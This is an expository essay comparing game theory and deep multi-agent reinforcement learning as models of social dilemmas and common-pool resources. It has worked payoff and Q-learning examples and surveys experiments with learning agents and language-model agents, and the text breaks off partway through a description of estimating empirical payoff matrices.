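# Deep reinforcement learning and game theory as models of social dilemmas

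## Social dilemmas and two ways of studying them

A social dilemma is a situation in which mutual cooperation is better for everyone than mutual defection, yet temptation or fear leads each party to defect. Fishing fleets that share a stock face one, as do farmers who pump from the same aquifer. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has supplied the standard models for more than seventy years. The theorist specifies the players, their options and the value of each outcome, then works out which combinations of choices are stable. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a newer approach, researchers place simulated agents in an environment without telling them how it works, and the agents learn how to behave by trial and error. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to do this, so that agents can work from images or other complex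 input.

### Payoffs, greed and fear

The study of social dilemmas usually starts with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version given in *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), police hold two suspects in separate cells and can prove only a lesser charge, which carries a year in prison for each. They offer both the same deal. A suspect who testifies against a silent partner goes free while the partner serves three years, and if both testify, both serve two. Testifying shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does, so both testify and serve two years, although they would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

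Four letters describe any symmetric two-player game of this kind. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P the punishment each gets when both defect. When one player defects against a cooperator, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. A game in which each player makes one choice and a table gives the payoffs is a matrix game. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when four conditions hold:

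1. R > P: mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation is better than cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is greed, or P > S, which is fear, or both.

*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) still uses the same four. "Greed" and "fear" here mean the payoff differences T − R and P − S. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* defines them this way and explicitly sets aside what the words suggest about feelings.

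Three games show the possible combinations, with the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

| Game | R | S | T | P | Reason to defect | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | greed and fear | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | greed | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | fear | both cooperate, or both defect |

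A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In a small payoff table, equilibria can be found by checking whether either player would do better by switching from each outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who leaves mutual cooperation goes from 3 to 4, and a cooperator facing a defector goes from 0 to 1 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, since a player who leaves it drops from 1 to 0. In Chicken, a player who leaves mutual defection goes from 0 to 1, and the stable outcomes are the two in which one player cooperates and the other defects. In Stag Hunt, nobody wants to leave mutual cooperation, because 4 is the best payoff in the table. Mutual defection is also stable, and a player who doubts the other has good reason to keep defecting. Chicken and Stag Hunt each have one further equilibrium, in which both players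 randomise. With these payoffs, each player cooperates half the time and expects a payoff of 2.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) defines a social dilemma more narrowly, as a game in which joint cooperation maximises total welfare but a player can gain by abandoning it alone. This excludes Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Stag Hunt does satisfy the four inequalities, and that wider definition is more useful for studying learners, because agents that start out knowing nothing about each other can get stuck in the bad equilibrium of a Stag Hunt just as they can in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

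When the same players meet repeatedly, a strategy can respond to what happened earlier. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move, while grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Whether such threats work depends on how much players value future rewards. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the worth of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − γ) and always defecting is worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperating is better when γ exceeds one third. The folk theorem extends this kind of result to a very wide range of outcomes. Ioannou and Romero (2014), in *Learning with repeated-game strategies*, simulated players who learn which whole strategy to adopt. Grim trigger was the most common strategy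 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the pairs that settled quickly tended to settle on cooperation.

### Games in which the world changes

A repeated matrix game resets after every round. A fishery does not: this year's catch alters what there is to catch next year. Markov games, also called stochastic games, add that missing piece. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* credits the concept to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, and Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), brought it into reinforcement learning. A Markov game consists of:

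- a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment
- for each player, an observation of the state, which may leave much of it out
- for each player, a set of actions
- the environment dynamics, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the present state and everyone's actions
- for each player, a reward that depends on the state and on everyone's actions.

Take two boats on a lake. The state is the quantity of fish and the position of the boats, the observation is a sonar reading, and the action is the day's catch. The dynamics say how the remaining fish breed, and the reward is what the catch sells for. Each player follows a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to the probabilities of its actions. It tries to make its expected return as large as possible, where the return is the discounted sum of its rewards:

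r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. Littman points out that γ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. The expected total reward is then the same whether the game may stop at any step or runs forever with discounting.

Two familiar models are special cases of a Markov game. With only one player, it is a Markov decision process, the setting for which researchers first developed most reinforcement learning. With only one state, it is a repeated matrix game in which the state never changes and there is nothing to observe. If both players stick to a fixed action, a player who earns r per round has a return of r/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9, the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 become 30, 0, 40 and 10. Every payoff grows by the same factor, so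 all four inequalities still hold. Leibo and colleagues apply the same inequalities to the returns of whole policies in games with many states, which they call sequential social dilemmas.

In the one-state case, a policy that depends only on the current observation cannot play tit-for-tat, because the observation does not include the other player's last move. The modeller has to add memory, for instance by letting the state record the last pair of moves.

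### The commons

Many practical social dilemmas concern a common-pool resource. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) define this as a resource that users find difficult or impossible to keep one another from using, and where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the rest. Fisheries, grazing land, groundwater and irrigation systems are examples. Renewable common-pool resources have a stock, such as the fish in the sea, and a flow, such as the yearly growth that boats can take without depleting the stock. The size of the flow depends on the state of the stock.

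The standard argument about what happens next comes from Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Econlib, an online economics library, traces the reasoning back to the Oxford economist William Forster Lloyd, who lectured in 1832. Hardin asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all, where a herdsman is considering adding one more animal. He alone receives the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1. Everybody shares the damage from overgrazing, so his share is only a fraction of −1. The sum is positive, so he adds the animal, then another, and every other herdsman does the same until the pasture is ruined.

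Hardin's figures are schematic, but a small example shows what his argument requires. Suppose ten herdsmen share the pasture, and an extra animal earns its owner 1 but does 2 units of damage, shared equally. The owner bears 0.2 of the damage and comes out 0.8 ahead, whatever the other nine do. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and suffers 2, ending up 1 worse off than if nobody had. This is a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma. A sole owner of the pasture would bear the full 2 and so would not add the animal. More generally, Perolat and colleagues state that users keep taking more as long as their share of the extra social cost is smaller than their own extra gain. A single user who sees the problem gains nothing by holding back, because that user gives up the benefit and still suffers from everyone else's harvest.

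Hardin concluded that only private property or what he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" could prevent ruin. This is too strong as a prediction about people. Human communities often organise themselves to look after a shared resource, as Perolat and colleagues acknowledge, and much of the research on the subject tries to explain how they manage it. Hardin's arithmetic is sound given its assumptions, but it reduces the problem to a single decision. It leaves out how the resource recovers or collapses over time, how herdsmen observe and respond to one another, and how they learn.

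### Learning from rewards

A reinforcement learner knows which actions it can take and sees the rewards that follow. It has to work out the rest. A good way in is the value of an action, written Q(s, a): the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent that had the right Q for every state and action would need nothing else, because it could look up its current state and pick the action with the highest value. Computing these values directly requires the environment dynamics. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates them from experience instead. After each step the agent has seen a state s, its own action a, a reward r and the next state s′, and it makes one correction:

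Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The update adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the new state, then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards that total. For example, if the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has a value of 3, and γ is 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises from 2 to 2.17.

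This formula does not include the dynamics. Littman explains that the method doesn't need them because the agent experiences each next state exactly as often as the dynamics produce it, so many small corrections average over the possible next states with the right weights. Methods that never estimate the dynamics are called model-free.

An agent that always took the action it currently rates best might never discover a better one. Most Q-learners therefore act at random with a small probability ε, the exploration rate. Leibo and colleagues started their agents at ε = 1, entirely random behaviour, and lowered it steadily to 0.1 during training. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved that the estimates converge to the true values if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, α shrinks at a suitable pace, and the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state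 and action.

A table of action values becomes impractical in a realistic environment. Each observation in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues is a small colour image, 16 by 21 cells with three colour values per cell, or 1,008 numbers in all. Even if every number could only be 0 or 1, a table would need about 10³⁰³ rows. A table is also impractical for a stock measured as a real number, since the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same value twice. A neural network solves this by computing the action values from the observation, so that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to similar ones. Leibo and colleagues used a small network with two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs, one for each action. However, Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge, since Watkins had already shown that it may fail to do so when the values are not stored in a table.

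Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, adjust the policy directly to make actions that led to high returns more likely. This suits continuous actions, such as a catch in tonnes, where there is no short list of values to compare.

### Several learners at once

The simplest way to put several such agents into one Markov game is to leave them unchanged, as independent learners. Each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) accept this approach when the other agents behave in a fixed way, but warn that it can fail when they adapt.

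In Stag Hunt, the better action depends on how often the partner cooperates. If the partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 2.4 on average and defecting earns 2.2. If the partner's rate falls to 40 per cent, cooperating earns 1.6 and defecting earns 1.8, so defecting becomes the better action even though the rules of the game are the same. From one learner's point of view, the environment is non-stationary because it changes as the other agent learns, so the convergence proof of Watkins and Dayan no longer applies.

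In an early experiment, Littman trained one Q-learner against another for a million steps in a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid. The resulting policy won 76 per cent of its games against a hand-written opponent, well ahead of policies from an algorithm that Littman had designed with game theory in mind. Littman then froze the policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The frozen policy won no games against this challenger, because Q-learning had produced a policy with no randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Soccer is pure conflict and so not a social dilemma, but in social dilemmas too, how good a learned policy looks depends heavily on the other players.

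In true social dilemmas, the usual worry is that agents will end up defecting. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) notes that this also applies to current algorithms. Despite their many refinements, each agent still maximises its own return, and independent learning often ends in mutual defection unless somebody changes the rewards or incentives.

Whether any of this counts as a flaw depends on what the researcher wants to know. Shoham and colleagues complained that work on multi-agent learning mixed up several aims. They distinguished five, two of which matter most here. The prescriptive aim is to work out how an agent should learn or act to do well, and the descriptive aim is to find out how natural agents, such as people, animals or organisations, learn alongside each other. In reply, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) argued in *An economist's perspective on multi-agent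 learning* that only some of the five aims matter to economics, and Stone (2007) argued in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question* that the field is wider than game theory can usefully frame.

Researchers with the prescriptive aim would consider an agent badly designed if it ignored its partner's learning. Leibo and colleagues take the descriptive view and ask what social effects emerge when every agent follows a given learning rule. On that view, non-stationarity belongs in the model because real people also face others who are changing their minds. Leibo and colleagues describe independence as a form of bounded rationality in which agents do not reason about one another's learning.

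Shoham and colleagues insist that descriptive work needs strong justification for its learning rule, ideally from experiments on behaviour. Leibo and colleagues point out that neuroscientists have observed signals in the brain that resemble the corrections in Q-learning, and that algorithms of this class are a candidate theory of how animals form habits. This gives some support to the update rule, but much weaker support to a particular network trained over 40 million steps on a game of collecting apples. Perolat and colleagues, who also work descriptively, claim less. They call their model reductionist, as game theory is, and expect new insight because it makes different assumptions.

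## What it means to learn without knowing the environment's dynamics

Nobody tells the agents in these simulations how their environment works. That can mean several things, and arguments about realism often slide from one to another. It helps to ask four questions separately:

- What does the agent know at the start about the dynamics, the payoffs and the other agents?
- What does the analyst who runs the study know?
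- Does the agent build a model of its own, an estimate of what follows from what?
- How much of the current state can the agent observe?

Knowing an environment's dynamics is separate from observing its current state, and an agent can have either without the other. A fisher with perfect sonar, for example, may have no idea how fish breed. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, agents walk around a map collecting apples, which grow back faster where more uncollected apples are nearby. The researchers wrote that rule, but the agents start without it and never try to estimate it. They also see only a window of the map around them.

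"Model-free" means only that an algorithm does not build a model of the environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that a model-free algorithm can train inside a simulator that contains a complete model of the environment, so long as the algorithm treats the simulator as a black box that returns the next state. Rawat also describes two cultures that use the word "model" differently. Economists, who want to understand the world, mean a specification of people's preferences, beliefs and constraints together with an equilibrium concept. Reinforcement learning researchers, who want to control something, mean the environment dynamics plus the reward function. An economist can therefore write down a rich economic model and solve it with a model-free algorithm.

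### A fisher who knows the rule

Take a fisher with a private lake whose stock is either healthy or poor. Each year the fisher harvests hard or lightly:

| Stock | Harvest | Pays | Stock next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| healthy | hard | 3 | poor |
| healthy | light | 2 | healthy |
| poor | hard | 1 | poor |
| poor | light | 0 | healthy |

A hard harvest always gives a reward 1 higher than a light one this year and leaves the stock poor. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

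If the fisher knows this table, the problem is one for dynamic programming, the classical way of planning over time. It solves the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and the maximum is over the actions a. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by its probability P. In this lake every probability is 0 or 1. If a light harvest restored a poor stock only four years in five, the calculation would weight the value of a healthy stock by 0.8 and the value of a poor one by 0.2.

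Harvesting a healthy stock lightly forever earns 2 a year, which is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A poor stock is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to a fisher who lets it recover at once, compared with 10 for harvesting it hard forever. One hard harvest from a healthy stock, followed by recovery, is therefore worth 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, which is 0.8 less than light harvesting. Light harvesting earns 1 less this year but leaves a healthy stock next year, which is worth 2 more than a poor stock, or 1.8 after discounting. If the discount factor γ were below one half, even a fisher who knew everything about the lake would harvest it hard every year, because future harvests would count for too little to make up for the smaller catch now.

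A computer usually finds these values by setting them all to zero, applying the right-hand side of the Bellman equation to every state and action, and repeating with the new values. After one sweep, a healthy stock has a value of 3 and hard harvesting looks better in every state. In the second sweep, hard harvesting of a healthy stock is worth 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and light harvesting is worth 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7. From then on the ranking is right, and each further sweep removes a tenth of the remaining error.

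### A fisher who has to find out

Q-learning tries to solve the same equation without a table of transition probabilities. According to Rawat, dynamic programming reduces the average error over all possible next states, whereas reinforcement learning reduces the error at the one transition it has just sampled. Sampling means that each step takes little computation and nobody has to write down any probabilities, which helps when a simulator is easier to build than a formula. However, convergence is slower. In Rawat's simulations, exact dynamic programming generally does as well as learning or better where it can be computed at all.

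Suppose the fisher is a Q-learner with α = 0.1 and every estimate starting at zero, and happens to try each option once in the first four years:

| Year | Stock | Harvest | Reward plus discounted best estimate for next year | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | light | 2 + 0.9 × 0 = 2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | healthy | hard | 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | poor | hard | 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 | 0.1 |
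| 4 | poor | light | 0 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 | 0.027 |

The learner now rates the hard harvest higher in both states because it accounts for the future only through its estimates of the next state's value, which started at zero and have barely changed. Its discount factor is the same as the informed fisher's, so impatience does not explain the preference.

Without exploration, a fisher following these estimates would harvest hard in year 5, find the stock poor in year 6, and harvest hard every year after that. Its estimate for harvesting a poor stock hard would climb towards 10, which is correct for a fisher who never does anything else. Its estimate for letting the stock recover would stay at 0.027, though the true value is 18, because the fisher would never try it again. With an exploration rate of 0.1 and two actions, the fisher tries recovery in about one poor year out of twenty.

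Repeating the same four-year programme instead means that the fisher tries every option equally often. Even then, hard harvesting of a healthy stock has a higher estimated value than light harvesting at the end of each of the first fourteen rounds. Light harvesting overtakes it in the fifteenth, after sixty years, by 3.006 to 3.004. Both estimates are still far below the true values of 20 and 19.2, but a learner only needs to rank the options correctly to act well.

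### Keeping a model

Most of that slowness comes from being model-free. If the lake always responds the same way, a fisher who recorded what followed each harvest would know the whole table after year 4. Two sweeps of dynamic programming over those records would give light harvesting the higher value, and the fisher could act on that in year 5. A model-based learner like this one also starts without knowing the dynamics, but it estimates them and uses the estimate to plan.

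An agent can also combine the two. In Dyna-Q, which grew out of the computer scientist Richard Sutton's work in 1990, the agent makes an ordinary Q-learning update after every real step and stores what happened. It then picks several stored transitions at random and applies the same update to each.

Rawat compared these learners in a six-by-nine grid maze with a reward only at the goal, giving each 3,000 steps and repeating the experiment with thirty random seeds. Plain Q-learning reached the goal 3.5 times on average, while Dyna-Q reached it 39.2 times with five replays per step and 52.0 times with fifty. When a plain Q-learner reaches the goal, it updates its value estimate for only the last step of its route, so the reward's effect on its estimates spreads back one cell per visit, whereas replay also spreads this effect between real steps.

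Having a model did not help every learner. One that used a small neural network as its model reached the goal only 4.0 times, because the network needed far more real experience before its predictions became useful. It also planned by a different method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the model. A model can also go out of date when the environment changes. After 1,000 steps, Rawat moved the only gap in the maze's wall without telling the agents. The learner with fifty replays had reached the goal 42.2 times by then, but only 9.8 more times in the remaining 2,000 steps.

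### A second fisher

When two fishers share the lake, each is paid as before, but next year's stock is healthy only if both harvest lightly, and poor otherwise.

In the standard game-theoretic treatment, the rules are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on. The players can work out that the game has several equilibria. In the best, both always harvest lightly and each gets 20. In the worst, both always harvest hard, and each gets 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12 if they start from a healthy stock. Common knowledge doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach, but it lets each player see that 20 is better for both and expect the other to see it too.

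An independent learner sees only the fish stock and its own rewards. It doesn't know the environment's dynamics, or that there is another boat. When it harvests lightly, the stock is sometimes healthy afterward and sometimes poor, as though the fish bred unpredictably.

How unreliable the dynamics seem depends on the partner. Suppose the partner harvests lightly with probability p each year. A light harvest still gives up 1 this year, and a healthy stock is still worth 2 more than a poor one, but restraint now secures a healthy stock only with probability p, so its expected benefit is 1.8p. Light harvesting is the better choice only if p is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

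Two beginners that act at random each harvest lightly half the time, which is below that threshold. A learner that estimated its values perfectly during this phase would find that hard harvesting has the higher value, 12 versus 11.9. If it then harvested hard more often, the other fisher would have a stronger reason to do the same. A newcomer paired with an experienced, restrained partner in the same lake would learn that light harvesting has the higher value.

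As in the Stag Hunt example, the rules stay fixed, but the better action depends on what the partner does. If an agent doesn't model its partner, the rule it faces for next year's stock depends on a hidden p, which changes whenever the partner learns. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that running single-agent algorithms side by side breaks the Markov assumption that the current state and the agent's action are enough to predict what comes next. When this assumption fails, the learners may never converge.

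Learning a model from past experience is only a partial remedy, because a model fitted while the partner was acting at random becomes less accurate as the partner changes. Better observation would help more. If a fisher could see the other boat's catch, it could learn the fixed rule for how the environment responds to each pair of harvests, and would then only have to track the partner's behaviour.

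### Is ignorance realistic?

One argument for using learning agents as models of people is that neither the agents nor people who share a resource know the dynamics of their environment. This would make the agents more faithful models than the fully informed players of game theory. Perolat and colleagues make part of this argument when they call reliance on knowing a model of the environment unrealistic for studying independent interaction, although they don't claim that their own model is more realistic overall.

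The premise about people is largely right. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, observe that people rarely have a full view of their own payoffs and act on local rules of thumb. But people who don't know the exact rule can still know a lot about their environment. Someone who has never fished knows that fish come from other fish and that the neighbours want them too. If a small catch came the year after a big one, that person would immediately suspect that the big catch was the cause, a link the Q-learner took decades to learn. Rawat notes more generally that animals quickly acquire behaviour that blank-slate algorithms need millions of trials to find, because animals start with innate expectations, basic physical knowledge and parental care.

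Agents do not know the environment's dynamics when training begins, but this becomes less true as they train. In his section of *Perspectives on adaptive dynamical systems* (Sawicki, Berner and colleagues, 2023), Wolfram Barfuss considers the idealised case in which agents gather experience much faster than they change their policies. They then learn as if they had a perfect model of the environment and of the other agents' current behaviour. On this account, even after long training, each agent responds well to what the others do now but does not foresee that they will change.

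The amount of training is itself a problem. In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, the agents learned to harvest every apple, and their harvests began to recover only after about 1,500 episodes. Each episode lasted about 1,000 steps and began with the apples restored. A real fishing village can't deplete the same lake hundreds of times and have it restored each time. Training can reasonably be read as a stand-in for evolution or for what a culture accumulates over generations, but some of the best evidence for the approach doesn't support that reading. The evidence Barfuss cites from neuroscience, psychology and economics concerns how individuals learn from reward, and it doesn't show that traditions or genes follow the same update rule.

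Although the agents don't know the environment's dynamics, the researchers do. They control the process that generates their data and can easily produce millions of trajectories from it, which Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence". But someone has to choose the simulator's rules, such as how fast the apples grow back. If that rule is wrong for real fisheries, the agents will still adapt to it. A game theorist who writes down a growth equation also has to assume how the resource grows, so neither approach is more realistic on this point.

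Sometimes the analyst doesn't know the environment's dynamics either. Rawat describes a project that set prices on the Chinese shopping site Tmall. No accurate simulator of the market existed, so the team could not use trial and error on the scale of the commons experiments. Instead, it trained a Q-network on records of past pricing decisions by human specialists, checked it against transactions held back from training, and then ran it on live customers for 15 to 30 days.

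The argument also leaves out a third kind of model, in which people estimate how their world works from data and act on the estimate. Economists have studied such models since at least the 1980s, including cases where people's beliefs are wrong and stay wrong. Rawat discusses the Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which an agent settles on whichever explanation, of those its beliefs allow, best fits the data its own behaviour produces. Our fisher can end up in such an equilibrium by believing that a poor stock never recovers, harvesting it hard every year, and so never seeing evidence to the contrary. The stuck Q-learner behaves in exactly the same way, but this fisher acts on a belief that an interviewer could ask about and a biologist could correct. This kind of model seems a more natural description of many real disputes over a commons.

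An agent is not a good model of people just because it, like them, doesn't know the environment's dynamics. A better, narrower argument for using learning agents is that they show which outcomes trial and error can reach when nobody works out the game in advance, which equilibrium analysis alone does not show.

### Agents that have read about fisheries

Language models don't fit neatly into the distinction between agents that know an environment's dynamics and agents that learn without knowing them. Researchers now use these models as players in commons games, and their training text already covers fish stocks, Hardin and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their networks usually don't change during the game. The particular environment may be new to them, but their training gives them some knowledge of similar ones.

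A fishery experiment by Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, shows how much prior knowledge language models bring to such a problem. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches simultaneously, without communicating, and the remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. In the first month one agent described the lake as a logistic growth model, the standard textbook curve, with a growth rate of 1. This did not quite match the rule it had been given, because 50 tons would grow by 25 in a month under the logistic curve but grow by 50 in this lake. All five agents nevertheless asked for 10 tons, the largest equal catch from which the lake fully recovers. A Q-learner could not work out that catch before its first move, because it has to learn from the results of its actions.

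The agents' restraint depended on their prompt as well as their knowledge. The prompt told them to work out from the situation how to divide a shared resource. Across three versions of the game, groups with that prompt sustained the resource for an average of 85 per cent of the twelve rounds. Groups using the same model with a standard reason-then-act prompt averaged about 27 per cent, though they presumably had the same textbook knowledge.

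*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci et al., 2026) found a similar weakness. Four copies of a model play households that draw on a shared energy reserve, which replenishes fastest when half full. Each household aims to keep its own power on. When demand stayed at or below the peak replenishment rate, groups from all three model families (GPT, Gemini and Grok) kept the reserve healthy. When demand exceeded that rate by a fifth, 29 of 30 groups nearly emptied the reserve within 24 rounds, though they could have avoided this by cutting some of their flexible use. The paper calculates that even purely self-interested households would have preserved the reserve with a discount factor of 0.95, but not with 0.90.

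The four questions from the start of this section give reason for caution about calling the models short-sighted. The agents knew from the prompt that more energy flows in when the reserve has room and none when it is full. They were not told that the inflow also shrinks as the reserve runs low, which makes draining it so harmful. They saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds, so they couldn't learn this from experience either. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that limited planning, a partial understanding of renewal and a failure to coordinate could each explain the result. Asking for more reasoning helped the Gemini groups a great deal but did not help the other two.

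People seem to manage a shared resource better than language models do. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) reports that human groups sharing an apple commons typically finished with apples left, while groups of language models tended to eat them all. The researchers then tested only humans on a version that was four times as long and had slower regrowth, because the language models had already exhausted the apples in the easier version.

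The models' prior knowledge confounds research on how cooperation develops. Gupta and colleagues worry that agents shown a clear payoff rule may simply retrieve a strategy from their training data. Their commons game therefore withholds the payoff function, and agents have to infer the consequences of harvesting and punishing from what happens to them and to others. This brings the set-up closer to a Q-learner's, but it can't remove the models' general knowledge, such as what overharvesting does to a renewable resource.

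The models may also fail to act on what they know. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a game where six players pay into a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool missed its target, all players lost their remaining money with a probability that the researchers varied from 0 to 1. For the group as a whole, reaching the target is worth the cost only when that probability is above one half. When asked separately, several models correctly said whether contributing or holding back would pay more on average, and changed their answer as the risk changed, but their contributions hardly changed. Four of the five kept contributing even when the risk was zero and a contribution could only lose them money. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered reduced these zero-risk contributions for most of them, but only GPT-5.6 Luna then contributed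 little at low risk and its full share at high risk.

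## Cooperation as a learned policy instead of a single choice

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing an option labelled "cooperate". There is no way to do this clumsily or too late. Hunting in a pack or keeping a truce takes skill, and someone who is willing to cooperate may still not know how. Leibo and colleagues built their 2017 paper around this difference. They list five features of real dilemmas that matrix games leave out:

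- The dilemma extends over time.
- Cooperation and defection are properties of whole policies. A step to the left is neither.
- Cooperation comes in degrees.
- Players choose only roughly at the same time, because each can see what the other is starting to do and adjust.
- Players have only partial information about the world and about what the others are doing.

Game theory can represent cooperation as a policy, such as tit-for-tat, and as a matter of degree, since a player of a repeated game can cooperate in 60 per cent of the rounds. It is harder for game theory to do without labels for individual moves, because even in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma every move is defined as cooperation or defection before anyone plays.

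*Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem using Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only while somebody keeps a river clean. A matrix version would offer two choices, "clean" and "eat". In the full game, agents can share the work by taking turns at the river, which requires trust, or by each cleaning one stretch and eating the apples nearby, which requires boundaries. In the matrix version, both arrangements count as mutual cooperation. Hertz and colleagues also note that the rules of long-lasting fisheries mostly govern where, when and how people may fish, and much less often how much they may catch.

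The same paper acknowledges the advantages of matrix games. Any laboratory can run the same payoff table, and theory supplies an optimal strategy to compare with what people do. A richer model loses some of these advantages. Leibo and colleagues accept that if their model led to the same conclusions as a matrix game, Occam's razor would favour the matrix game.

### Sorting policies

Formally, a sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game M, a set of cooperative policies Πᶜ and a set of defecting policies Πᴰ, with no policy in both sets. To sort the policies, the analyst picks a measure of behaviour α, such as aggressiveness, and two thresholds:

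- π belongs to Πᶜ exactly when α(π) < α_c
- π belongs to Πᴰ exactly when α(π) > α_d

Suppose α is the number of shots an agent fires per hundred steps, and the thresholds are 5 and 15. A policy that fires twice counts as cooperative, one that fires twenty times as defecting, and one that fires ten times as neither. Leibo and colleagues leave the gap between the thresholds on purpose, because cooperation comes in degrees.

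The analyst then takes a policy from each set and works out how they do against each other. Write V(π, π′) for the expected return of a player that follows π against a partner that follows π′, starting from state s. The four payoffs are:

- R = V(πᶜ, πᶜ)
- S = V(πᶜ, πᴰ)
- T = V(πᴰ, πᶜ)
- P = V(πᴰ, πᴰ)

Together these payoffs form an empirical payoff matrix, in which each player chooses one of two policies for the whole game. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some states, the payoffs satisfy the four social dilemma inequalities. The paper's argument depends on the fact that many different Markov games can produce the same matrix.

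### Gathering

Leibo and colleagues designed two games to test this. In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, which the researchers varied to make apples scarce or plentiful. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice is "tagged" and removed from the game for a number of steps, which the researchers also varied. Tagging earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to collect apples without competition.

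Pairs of agents trained for 40 million steps in each version of the game, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. The researchers measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in play. Agents fired more when apples grew back slowly and when a tagged agent stayed out of play for longer. The second result may sound odd because Leibo and colleagues call the length of the absence the "cost of conflict", but the absence hurts the tagged agent and gives the shooter more time alone with the apples. Differences between versions appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed the rate of fire, it almost always raised it.

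When apples were very plentiful, agents did not learn to attack. The apples reappeared faster than one agent could collect them, so an agent gained nothing by removing the other. A game theorist could have predicted this much without a simulation, since removing a competitor is more valuable when apples are scarce.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both wolves are within the radius. The rule is meant to reflect the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one.

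Defecting here means hunting alone. The measure of defection is two minus the average number of wolves present at a capture, so 0 means the wolves always share and 1 means they never do. The wolves shared more captures when the reward for a team capture was larger relative to the reward for a lone one, and when the capture radius was wider. They learned two ways of cooperating. Sometimes they met first and then moved in on the prey together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before touching it.

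### From trained agents to a payoff table

To estimate the payoff matrices, Leibo and colleagues went through the following steps:

1. Collect cooperators and defectors. For Gathering, the cooperators came from versions with plentiful apples and short absences, and the defectors from versions with scarce apples and long ones. For Wolfpack, the cooperators came from versions with a wide capture radius and a large team bonus, and the defectors from versions with a narrow radius and a small bonus.
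2. Draw one cooperator and one defector for each side.
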